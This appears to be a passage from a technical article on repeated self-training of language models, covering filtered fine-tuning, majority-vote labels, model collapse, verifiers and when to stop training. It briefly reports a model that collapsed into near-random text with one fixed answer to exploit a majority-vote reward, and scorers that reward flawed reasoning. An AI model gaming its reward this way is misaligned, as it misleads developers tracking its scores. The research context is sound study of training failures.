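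Repeating the loop reduces the number of samples needed. To train on the top 0.1% in one round, a developer needs about 1,000 samples for every response kept. Three rounds at q = 0.1 need ten samples per kept response in each round, or 30 in total. With normally distributed rewards, the mean reward would be 1.76 standard deviations above the original mean after the first round, 2.67 after the second and 3.37 after the third. Sessa and colleagues recommend many rounds with n as low as 2, partly because this requires fewer samples and partly because small errors in estimating a response's quantile matter more when n is large.

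Because rounds compound, a developer can also reach an extremely strict cut-off without choosing one. In the earlier example based on Gao and colleagues' curve, the gain peaked at n = 100 and vanished at about five million. Two perfectly fitted rounds of best-of-10 would reach that peak, and seven would pass the point where the gain vanishes. Real training falls short of its target, so it would take more rounds. A developer can estimate the shortfall by checking how many of the new model's responses clear the old cut-off, since all of a perfectly fitted model's responses would.

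A verifier's pass/fail rewards don't compound like this, because once the model has reached the target, every response passes and a second filter removes nothing. ReST-EM's later gains must have come from imperfect fitting or from prompts that had no correct solution in the first round. For example, a prompt with a 1% pass rate has a 28% chance of at least one correct solution in 32 samples. If training on other prompts raises the pass rate to 5%, the chance rises to 81% in the next round.

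### A worked example of errors that pass

Suppose 50% of a model's answers are sound, 10% are flawed but pass the filter, and 40% fail. The filter removes the 40%, leaving five sound answers for every flawed one, so the flawed share rises from 10% to 16.7%. If the fine-tuned model reproduces this mix exactly, all its answers pass the filter, and the flawed share stays at 16.7% in every later round.

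The ratio of flawed to sound answers was already 1 to 5 before filtering. It stays there only because both kinds pass equally often. In general, each round multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by

pass rate of flawed answers / pass rate of sound answers.

Suppose the scorer is a noisy judge that accepts all of those flawed answers but rejects a random fifth of the sound ones. Sound answers then pass only 80% as often as flawed ones, so the odds that an answer is flawed grow by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 each round.

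| Rounds completed | Sound answers | Flawed answers | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% | 85% |
| 5 | 62% | 38% | 88% |
| 8 | 46% | 54% | 91% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 93% |

The model gives many more sound answers after the first round, but fewer after each later one. After eight rounds, it gives fewer than it did before training. Its pass rate rises in all ten rounds, so a developer who tracked only the pass rate would miss the decline.

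The odds of a flawed answer grow steadily only if the judge rejects sound answers at random. If it rejected them because of a fixed feature, such as an unusual layout, a single fully fitted round would remove that feature from the model's outputs. The remaining sound answers would then pass as often as the flawed ones, and the odds would stop growing.

The same multiplication can also reduce errors. If flawed answers passed 80% as often as sound ones, their share would fall to about 2% after ten rounds. This should help against lucky guesses, since a faulty method reaches the right answer less often than a sound one. But it works only with new problems, because on a fixed set the lucky solutions that passed once will pass again.

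### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested how much such errors matter over five rounds. In each round, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated eight solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K training problems, and training continued from the previous round's model. The strictest filter kept only solutions that had a correct final answer and passed three automated checks: the arithmetic was right, no quantity changed value without explanation, and no result was impossible, such as a negative number of people.

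The table shows percent accuracy on test problems. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of different solutions to the same problem overlaps, so a higher score means less variety.

| Solutions kept | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Self-BLEU, rounds 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 80.5 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 0.32, 0.64 |
| Correct answer | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 0.31, 0.41 |
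| Majority answer | 80.5 | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 0.31, 0.40 |
| Correct answer and checked reasoning | 80.5 | 84.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 0.30, 0.35 |

Without a filter, accuracy rose briefly and then fell well below its starting point. Checking only the answer brought most of its benefit in the first two rounds. The small decline after the third round is within the one to two points by which repeated evaluations of the same model differed. Checking the reasoning kept accuracy rising. On harder problems from MATH, it raised the score from 45.5% to 51.2%, while the answer-only filter reached 46.2%.

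Zhang attributes the plateau to flawed reasoning that compounds from round to round. The arithmetic checks suggest instead that errors persist without compounding, as in the first version of the worked example. In round 1, about 16% of solutions with correct answers failed the arithmetic check. After five rounds, 15% failed with answer-only filtering, 9% with the stricter filter, and 21% with no filter.

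The stricter filter rejected about 34% of the solutions with correct answers. These were probably not all lucky guesses, since bad reasoning seldom ends in the right number. The arithmetic check passed 84% of correct-answer solutions, the consistency check 87% and the plausibility check 92%. If the checks failed independently, 67% of solutions would pass all three, and the actual figure was 66%. Bad reasoning should often fail several checks at once, so many rejections may reflect small slips or quirks of the program. However, a manual audit of 100 rejected solutions gave low estimates of false rejection, between 1.8% and 3.5%. The filter clearly helped this model, but some of the benefit may have come from cleaner, more explicit working rather than the removal of lucky guesses.

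*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that self-improvement tends to go further when the signal guiding it is more reliable. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by tests, then learned judges, and finally the model's own confidence or agreement with itself. The survey presents this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. It also describes a study of reinforcement learning on code in which accuracy rose and then collapsed even though the pass/fail reward was verifiable, so a reliable check does not always prevent decline.

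### Majority votes that confirm shared mistakes

Majority answers worked almost as well as an answer key in Zhang's experiment, because the model already solved about 80% of the problems and most of its votes were right. Training on majority answers can do harm on problems where the most common answer is wrong. If a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, fitting the majority vote perfectly would make it give the wrong answer every time, with perfect agreement between samples.

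Two theoretical results describe this outcome for reinforcement learning. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies a simplified model of training on a single problem, with an added term that pulls the policy towards giving all answers equal probability. If this term is too weak, the policy almost always settles on whichever answer was most likely at the start.

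In the model, the strength needed to prevent this depends on when the developer adds the term. With ten possible answers, the required strength is 0.1 while the answers are nearly equally likely and 0.28 once the leading answer has half the probability. The term can keep a correct minority answer in the samples, but it can't make that answer the most likely one because it treats all answers alike.

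Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed a more extreme failure in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, sampling 32 responses to each of 16 problems per step and rewarding every response that matched the majority. Accuracy on three competition benchmarks at first rose about as fast as it did with real answers, and it roughly doubled at its peak. With DAPO, a set of about 17,400 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps. It then collapsed, while the reward and the KL divergence from the base model rose sharply.

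The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The reward is based on how well the model's answers match each other, so a model that always gives the same answer earns the highest possible reward, even if that answer doesn't depend on the question.

Shafayat and colleagues also took majority votes from the base model once, stored them, and trained on those labels throughout. Accuracy was about as high as with constantly updated votes, and training was much more stable. Stored labels differ from one problem to the next, so the model can't match them all by giving the same answer every time. They can still be wrong, but training can't make them worse. Filtered fine-tuning falls between fixed and constantly updated labels, because it keeps its labels for a round and then generates new ones. The risk grows with the number of times the developer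 relabels the data, not just with the number of training steps.

Training directly on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, without answers, did not produce the same collapse. The model settled on one answer to nearly every problem, but these answers depended on the problem and accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that once the samples agree on such a small set, little training signal remains. With a large set, the model keeps encountering new problems on which its samples disagree, and giving the same answer to everything becomes an easy way to raise the reward.

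Tests in other subjects may miss this kind of failure. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models that had collapsed when trained on mathematics with majority voting did about as well as before on code and general knowledge. The problem seems to be in what the model writes in the box for its final answer, and those tests don't use the box.

Self-generated labels don't have to get worse as the loop repeats. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), their accuracy rose over three iterations even as the selected problems became harder. That method also learns from a small set of problems with known answers and filters its own labels for reliability, so it has more ways to correct errors than voting alone.

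### Models that write their own questions

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does without a fixed set of questions. It starts with two copies of one model. The Challenger learns to write questions, and the Solver learns to answer them, with majority votes as labels. The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver's most common answer receives half of the votes. Such questions are neither too easy nor too hard, but the majority vote on them is easily wrong. According to VentureBeat, label accuracy fell from 79% in the first iteration to 63% in the third, as the questions became harder.

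In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for longer. With a Qwen3 base model of 4 billion parameters, the average score on seven mathematical benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three iterations, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A model with 8 billion parameters lost less, rising from 49.2 to 54.7 after three iterations and then falling to 53.1 by the fifth.

Wrong labels and repetitive questions are both possible causes. R-Zero penalises questions whose wording resembles others in the same batch, but the Challenger can avoid the penalty by changing the story around a familiar calculation or reusing a question from an earlier iteration. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones, the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%.

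R-Diverse stores earlier questions, penalises new ones that resemble them, and mixes some of the old ones into the Solver's training. It also translates each question into a short program and compares the programs, so that two puzzles with different stories but the same solution count as similar. With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving through all five iterations and reached 52.6. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%.

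R-Diverse still uses majority votes as labels, so bad labels alone can't explain why R-Zero declined. Removing the stored questions lowered the final score to 49.6, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it to 50.5, so either change alone was enough to avoid most of the decline. More varied questions may also have received more accurate labels, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of repetitive questions. The R-Zero figures come from a group that was promoting a competing method.

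Some systems of this kind run longer without a visible decline. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains a vision model on its own generated images and questions, reports that average accuracy was still rising after five iterations. The images are produced by code, so the system gets some outside feedback from whether the code runs.

### Accuracy rises while variety falls

A model can also improve on its main test while losing variety. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) called this self-improvement reversal. They first fine-tuned each of three models on the solutions supplied with a dataset. In each later round, each model wrote 50 solutions per problem and was trained on the correct ones. The table shows first-attempt accuracy in percent after the initial fine-tuning and in the best later round. The datasets cover everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming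 (MBPP).

| Model | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 65.4 → 72.2 | 41.6 → 53.9 | 5.9 → 8.1 | 19.0 → 21.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.4 → 77.8 | 61.8 → 68.9 | 11.6 → 15.4 | 35.2 → 35.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 75.4 → 78.1 | 66.4 → 69.1 | 15.3 → 18.7 | 44.2 → 44.8 |

Accuracy generally levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. For Mistral-7B, Wu and colleagues collected the problems that a later model solved on its first attempt and the initial model did not, then gave the initial model up to 64 attempts at each. The initial model solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that the later rounds mostly taught the model to choose correct answers it could already produce.

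The evidence for that conclusion is weaker on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options and random guessing would almost certainly find the right one in 64 attempts. On the programming and mathematics problems, success in 64 attempts is better evidence that the ability was already there.

Over repeated rounds of training, the solutions became more alike in wording, meaning and, for mathematics, the equations they used. Correct and incorrect solutions both lost variety. Models trained on GSM8K also became worse at algebra problems from MATH. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions raised overall accuracy on the algebra problems but widened the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest ones.

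ReST-EM had a better result. After fine-tuning, the largest PaLM 2 model beat the base model at every number of attempts tested, though its lead was usually greatest for a single attempt. With a majority vote over 64 samples, the fine-tuned model scored 48.8% on MATH, compared with 44.0% for the base model. The cap of ten solutions per problem and the restart from the base model may have helped preserve variety. The results are also compatible, because a model can lose some variety and still solve more problems when given many attempts.

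Variety can fall over repeated rounds even if the scorer has no preference between correct solutions. One cause is the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. If the model learns this distribution and the developer samples at T again, the power becomes 1/T². After t rounds, sampling is equivalent to using a temperature of T^t with the original model. Five rounds at 0.7 amount to a temperature of 0.17. If the original model chose between two continuations with probabilities of 60% and 40%, those probabilities would become about 92% and 8%.

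Keeping only a limited number of responses also reduces the variety of methods. Suppose the developer keeps ten correct responses to a prompt and the model learns to reproduce their mix of methods exactly. Two new responses then have a one-in-ten chance of copying the same training example. As a result, the chance that they use different methods falls by a tenth per round on average, to 59% of its original value after five rounds and 35% after ten. A method missing from the kept set disappears altogether. One that accounts for 10% of the correct responses has a 35% chance of disappearing in the first round.

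Real models lose variety more slowly than in this calculation, because they also learn methods from other prompts. In Zhang's unfiltered runs, the overlap between solutions took five rounds to double, even though the runs kept only one solution per problem, which would remove all variety at once in the calculation.

### Too few prompts

When every round uses the same prompts, the model memorises solutions to the training problems. More of its samples then pass the filter, but they are closer to copies of the previous round's training examples. The training set grows but contains less that is new. Accuracy on the training problems still rises, as it did for ReST-EM on APPS. Zhong and colleagues' five-round test on medical questions had a similar result, with accuracy under both STaR and ReST-EM rising and then falling.

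A model can memorise solutions to its training problems even when every kept answer is sound, so this failure differs from those caused by a bad scorer. It also differs from a general loss of variety, because the model may still write many different solutions to new problems. The clearest sign of memorisation is a growing gap between pass rates on training problems and on new ones.

*RemoteZero* (2026) tested whether more prompts help. A geospatial reasoning model was trained for six rounds on a fixed dataset. Its test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, but the gains were shrinking. In a separate experiment, the accumulated data doubled with each new version of the model, and accuracy kept improving. The paper concludes that the earlier plateau came mainly from the limited data. Because each larger dataset probably also meant more training, a cleaner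 test would fix the number of training steps and compare new prompts with further samples from the old ones.

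## Preventing decline and deciding when to stop

Repeated training on a model's own responses makes the model forget things that its samples happen to leave out, and teaches it whatever the scorer wrongly rewards. Adding human-written data and samples from earlier rounds can restore much of what the model forgets, but does little to correct the effects of the scorer's errors. Those require a better scorer or stopping earlier.

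### Replacing old data or adding to it

Model collapse is a loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on generated data. Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2023 after experiments with simple statistical models, image models and language models. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that in those experiments the amount of data stayed constant and every sample came from the previous model. They asked what happens if new data are added to the old data instead of replacing them.

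Researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size, and a fresh model was trained either on that dataset alone or on the original stories plus everything generated so far. When new data replaced old, the loss on held-out stories rose from one model to the next, and faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the data accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. Because accumulation also gives later models more training data, the researchers ran a control in which a dataset of only generated text grew at the same rate. The loss still rose, though more slowly.

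Their analysis of linear regression explains the difference. Each round of generation adds noise. If the first model has a squared error of E and new data always replace old, the nth model has a squared error of n × E. If data accumulate, the ith dataset makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives, so it adds only E/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. The tenth model's squared error is therefore 10E with replacement and 1.55E with accumulation. If the dataset grows but contains only generated data, it is 2.93E.

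None of these experiments filtered the data, and every model started from random weights. Filtered fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model, so restarting from that base model each round already restores some of what the model learned from human text. Accumulation doesn't fully prevent decline. In a test with images of faces, error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

### Where repeated selection leads

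Filtering changes the long-run outcome. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a model draws K samples, someone picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The chance of picking a sample is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, so the selection is a softened form of best-of-K.

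If K is very large, one round is exponential weighting with β = 1, and t rounds have the same effect as a single round with β = 1/t. If two responses start out equally likely but differ by one point of reward, the higher-reward response is 2.7 times as likely as the other after one round and 148 times as likely after five.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if rewards have a maximum and each model fits its training set exactly, the reward approaches that maximum and its variance falls to zero. Repeated training converges to the original model restricted to its highest-reward responses. A larger K speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

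More variety survives when more responses share the top reward. A reward model seldom gives two responses exactly the same score, so the final model would give nearly the same response to a prompt every time. A verifier gives all passing responses the same reward, so in theory they all survive in their original proportions. The theorem does not account for small samples and low temperatures, which reduce variety in practice.

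The paper illustrates the loss of variety with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the model eventually generated almost nothing but aeroplanes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's highest confidence in any class. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but some classes are easier to recognise, and the class proportions became steadily more unequal. When real photographs made up two-thirds of each training set, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

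### How much old data is enough

Suppose newly selected samples make up a fraction *a* of each training set and the rest are samples from the original model. If training fits this mixture exactly, every response keeps at least 1 − *a* of its original probability. With half the data from the original model, no skill can become less than half as common as it was, however many rounds follow. The mixture preserves the original model's mistakes in the same way, so a developer may prefer to mix in first-round samples that passed the filter instead.

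Old data can also limit how common a response becomes. Choosing one of K samples makes a response at most K times as likely, and the old data pull it back. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if a is below 1/K, the KL divergence from the original model never exceeds

ln((1 − a) / (1 − aK)).

For K = 4, the limit is 0.41 nats when a tenth of the data is new and 1.39 when a fifth is. At a quarter, the formula gives no limit. The same argument works for a hard cut-off with 1/q in place of K. A developer who keeps the top tenth would then need more than nine-tenths of the training set to be old data, but few would accept that. Unlike the quantilizer bound, this guarantee doesn't weaken with each round.

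Mixing in real data weakens the effect of a bad selection rule but doesn't remove it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who manipulated which samples the next model learned from. Adding real images moved the model's outputs closer to the real distribution, but a limited number of them didn't stop the attack.

### More than one scorer

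A model trained for a single reward converges on the outputs that reward scores highest. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) choose between two rewards at random for each selection, using the first with probability w and the second with probability 1 − w. Averaging the two scores wouldn't have the same effect, because an average is itself a single reward.

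The result holds only if each reward's best responses form a separate group and responses outside both groups become rarer every round. The model then settles on a mixture of the two groups. If neither reward assigns any value to the other's best responses, the first group's share of the mixture approaches w. If w = 0.5 and each reward scores the other group two points lower than its own, each group's final share is between 42% and 58%.

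On CIFAR-10, Falahati and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the generated images were spread over the ten classes. Entropy is 0 when all the images are in one class and 2.30 when they are spread evenly. It was 0.03 with one preferred class, 1.10 with two and 1.69 with five. But having two preferences helped only when their weights were nearly equal. With weights of 30% and 70%, the entropy was 0.04, whereas a stable 30:70 mixture of two classes would give 0.61. The less favoured class had almost vanished, which suggests that real training can easily break the theory's conditions.

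They also trained GPT-2, a small language model, towards two different response lengths. The model kept a wider range of lengths when the targets were further apart. In filtered fine-tuning, a developer could apply the idea by giving each scorer its own quota of places in the training set.

### What an outside verifier contributes

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a verifier can turn generated data into a source of information, whereas most theories of model collapse treat such data as a source of noise. In the paper, a regression model estimates its coefficients from a small real dataset, generates new data points and learns from those that a verifier accepts. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, which may be wrong, and accepts points close to its own predictions.

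In a single round, filtering makes the estimate less noisy but biases it towards the verifier's values. The round helps if the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias and enough samples pass. Over many rounds with growing numbers of accepted samples, the estimate converges to the verifier's values, even if they are wrong. As in the previous theory, stricter selection changes how fast the estimate converges but not the values it converges to.

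An example with a single coefficient shows how a biased verifier can help at first and then do harm. Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's value is 1, and the model starts at −3. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's value, the model's estimates are −3, −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75. The model is right after two rounds and then gets worse. With a stricter verifier that removes three-quarters of the distance each round, the model is right after one round and has reached 0.94 after three. A model that started at 3 would improve every round, but its error would never fall below 1.

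Yi and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then repeatedly retrained it on the tenth of its output for each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. They measured how far the generated images were from real ones using FID, where lower is better. After 40 rounds, the best version had an FID of 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real images. The verifier was trained on those same 60,000 images, so the new information probably came from them. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed.

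They also trained a 135-million-parameter language model to summarise news, keeping only the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose over the early rounds and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no meaningful gain. This filter also relied on outside knowledge, the human summaries, whereas a majority vote among the model's own answers uses none.

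### Removing noise and forgetting signal

Self-training can help for a while even without a verifier. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, explain this with a regression model that has more coefficients than training examples. The first model learns from noisy labels. Each later model learns from new inputs labelled by the model before it, but there are too few of them to reproduce that model fully. It therefore loses some of the previous model's random errors and some of the true signal.

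The errors point in no particular direction, so they fade quickly. Knowledge of a strong pattern, one that accounts for much of the variation in the inputs, fades more slowly. If v is the variance of the inputs along that pattern and τ is the ratio of coefficients to examples, minus one, the model keeps a fraction v/(v + τ) of the pattern at each fit. The table uses the paper's formulas with v = 25, τ = 1, a true coefficient of 1 and a label noise variance of 4.

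| Rounds of self-training | Error from forgetting | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The total is lowest after three rounds. Later rounds still erase knowledge but have little noise left to remove. If the noise variance were 1 instead of 4, the best number of rounds would be two, so training should stop sooner when the initial labels are cleaner.

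Weak patterns disappear first. After the initial fit and five rounds, the model still has 79% of a pattern with v = 25 but only 18% of one with v = 3. A language model could similarly first lose its rarer skills, which appear in few training examples.

The theory assumes that there is no filter and that each label is the model's exact prediction instead of a random sample. A good filter adds information every round, which should postpone the turning point. Wu, Yang and Sun found the same fall and rise in error when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a moderate amount of label noise. With more noise, the error kept falling for longer. They also derive a way to estimate the best number of rounds from the original labelled data, but it applies only to regression.

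### Samples from earlier rounds

In 2023, Meta's developers trained the third version of their Llama 2 chat models only on the best samples from the second. It improved overall, but when they read its responses, they found that it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines of poetry. For later versions they added the best samples from all earlier rounds, and they report that this solved the problem, though they give no figures.

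This remedy is a filtered form of accumulation, and it takes little extra work because the old samples already exist. Pooling all the samples and keeping the highest-scoring response to each prompt may not work, because later models usually earn higher rewards and their responses would displace most of the old ones. Reserving a share of the training set for earlier rounds avoids this. The developer should first rescore the old samples with the current scorer, or errors that earlier versions of the scorer missed will return.

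### Stopping near the peak

Decline can be sudden. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write programs, with a reward for passing tests. Accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps and was near zero by step 200. This was a single run, but accuracy also rose and then fell in shorter runs with other random seeds, though by less.

Lin then restarted training from saved copies of the model. The copy from step 50 reached 81% accuracy after 20 more steps, while the copy from step 150 ended at zero. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference version, didn't prevent the collapse. In one comparison, accuracy after each of three successive 50-step stages was 6%, 75% and 22% without the penalty, and 7%, 10% and 8% with it. Lin attributes this to the penalty tying each new stage to the already damaged model from the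 stage before.

The main experiment compared ways of running ten successive stages of up to 20 steps each. Under the early-stopping rule, each stage passed on its best saved model instead of its last. The next stage could run only three steps past the point where the previous one had peaked, within fixed limits.

| Method | Runs | Accuracy after the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 5 | 11.8% |
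| REINFORCE with early stopping | 3 | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 5 | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | 3 | 17.0% |

Early stopping nearly doubled the final accuracy of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. GRPO without early stopping did about as well as REINFORCE with it. Combining GRPO with early stopping helped in two of three runs. The third run ended its second-to-last stage above 30% but fell to zero in the last, so keeping the best model so far would have avoided most of that loss. The untrained model scored 25% in a related comparison, so on average none of these methods ended with a clear improvement.

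Noise can also look like a peak in the short stages. Under REINFORCE, accuracy within a stage fell by an average of 17 or 18 points from its highest reading to its last. Lin's test sets had 30 problems per stage. If each reading came from one attempt at each problem, and true accuracy stayed at 25%, the highest of 20 readings would be about 15 points above the average by chance. Noise can't explain a fall from 81% to near zero.

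All of these results come from policy-gradient training, so the step counts don't carry over to filtered fine-tuning. The updates are similar, though, because plain REINFORCE with pass/fail rewards works like filtered fine-tuning with a new batch at every step. A developer who resamples three or four times draws samples from far fewer versions of the model, but may take hundreds of steps on each batch. Saving the model several times within a round and starting the next round from the best version should therefore help in both cases. The restarts also suggest that once accuracy has collapsed, going back to an earlier model is better than continuing to train.

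### What to check in each round

Comparisons between rounds mean little unless the test prompts, sampling temperature and length limit stay the same. The developer should also run every check on the base model, since a slow decline can look harmless when each round is compared only with the one before.

| Measure | Bad reading | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out measure not used for selection | Flat or falling while the reward rises | Return to the last good model; correct the scorer or loosen the cut-off |
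| pass@k at large k | Falls while first-attempt accuracy rises | Raise the sampling temperature; add samples from earlier rounds |
| Accuracy by difficulty | Easy problems improve while hard ones get worse | Sample hard prompts more and cap the easy ones |
| Response length | Drifts with no gain in quality, or more responses hit the limit | Select among responses of similar length; check that training includes the end-of-response token |
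| Share of distinct responses | Falls among correct responses | Add new prompts; keep one response per method |
| Hand audit of kept samples | More flawed samples than in the last round | Correct the scorer, rescore the stored samples and repeat the round |

**Held-out measure.** The independent tests used to choose the cut-off can also show when to stop, if they are run on new prompts. In the theory of Yi and colleagues, the model moves towards outputs that the scorer rates highly, so its scores would keep rising even after its actual quality had peaked.

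**pass@k.** This is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If c of n sampled responses are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct responses out of 128, pass@1 is 1.6% and pass@64 is 75%. A fall at large k means that the model can no longer reach some problems it used to solve occasionally, and later rounds will have no correct samples of those to learn from. The measure says little about multiple-choice questions, where guessing inflates it.

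**Accuracy by difficulty.** The developer can group problems by the base model's pass rate, keep the groups fixed, and track accuracy in each one. The base model's accuracy should be measured on different samples from those used to define the groups, or the hard group will seem to improve by chance.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) explains why the groups may need different treatment. It analyses a simplified classification task in which an accurate selector chooses a fixed share of the examples. It is best to keep the hardest examples if the source that labels them is already very accurate, and the easiest if that source is poor.

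They use this to interpret published results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the AIME mathematics competition. Average accuracy was 56.7% after training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and 50.2% after training on 114,000. But on the hardest questions, accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. The datasets came from different projects and differed in more than size. Still, a developer whose model is falling behind on hard problems should try adding more of them to the training data before tightening the cut-off.

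**Response length.** Longer responses can reflect more careful reasoning or more padding, so the developer should interpret length alongside the held-out measure. Comparing the length of the kept responses with that of the whole pool gives an earlier warning. The developer should also track the share of responses that hit the length limit, because a stable average can hide a growing number that never finish.

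*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists the usual early signs of collapse: common tokens become more probable, entropy and the number of distinct word sequences fall, and accuracy drops first on rare names and unusual cases. Some loss of variety is welcome because a better model makes fewer kinds of mistakes. The developer should therefore count distinct methods or wordings only among correct responses. Each count should use the same number of responses and about the same amount of text, because longer samples contain more repetition.

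Measuring how closely new responses resemble the training examples also helps. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, found that image generators trained repeatedly on their own output shifted from making new images to copying their training images. The next model copied more when the training set was less varied. The correlation between the entropy of the training set and the logarithm of the new images' distance from it was 0.91. Choosing more varied training images slowed the shift toward copying. For a language model, the developer can look for long word sequences that new responses share with the training set.

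**Hand audit.** Reviewers should read a random sample of the kept responses, with responses from different rounds mixed together so that they can't tell which are new. Reading 100 responses per round reveals only large changes. A rise from 5 flawed responses to 10 could easily be chance, but a rise from 5 to 17 is unlikely to be. Detecting smaller changes requires larger audits or several rounds of results.

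A reasonable rule is to stop after two rounds with no clear gain on the held-out measure and keep the best earlier model. That model's score will be somewhat too high because it was picked for scoring best. If five equally good models each answer 500 problems and get about half right, the best of them will appear about 2.6 percentage points better than the average by luck. The chosen model therefore needs a second test on problems that weren't used to choose it.

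Deciding when to stop is harder when first-attempt accuracy is still rising but pass@k is falling. If users will see one answer to each question, another round may be worth the lost variety. If reinforcement learning comes next, it is safer to stop while the model can still find rare solutions.
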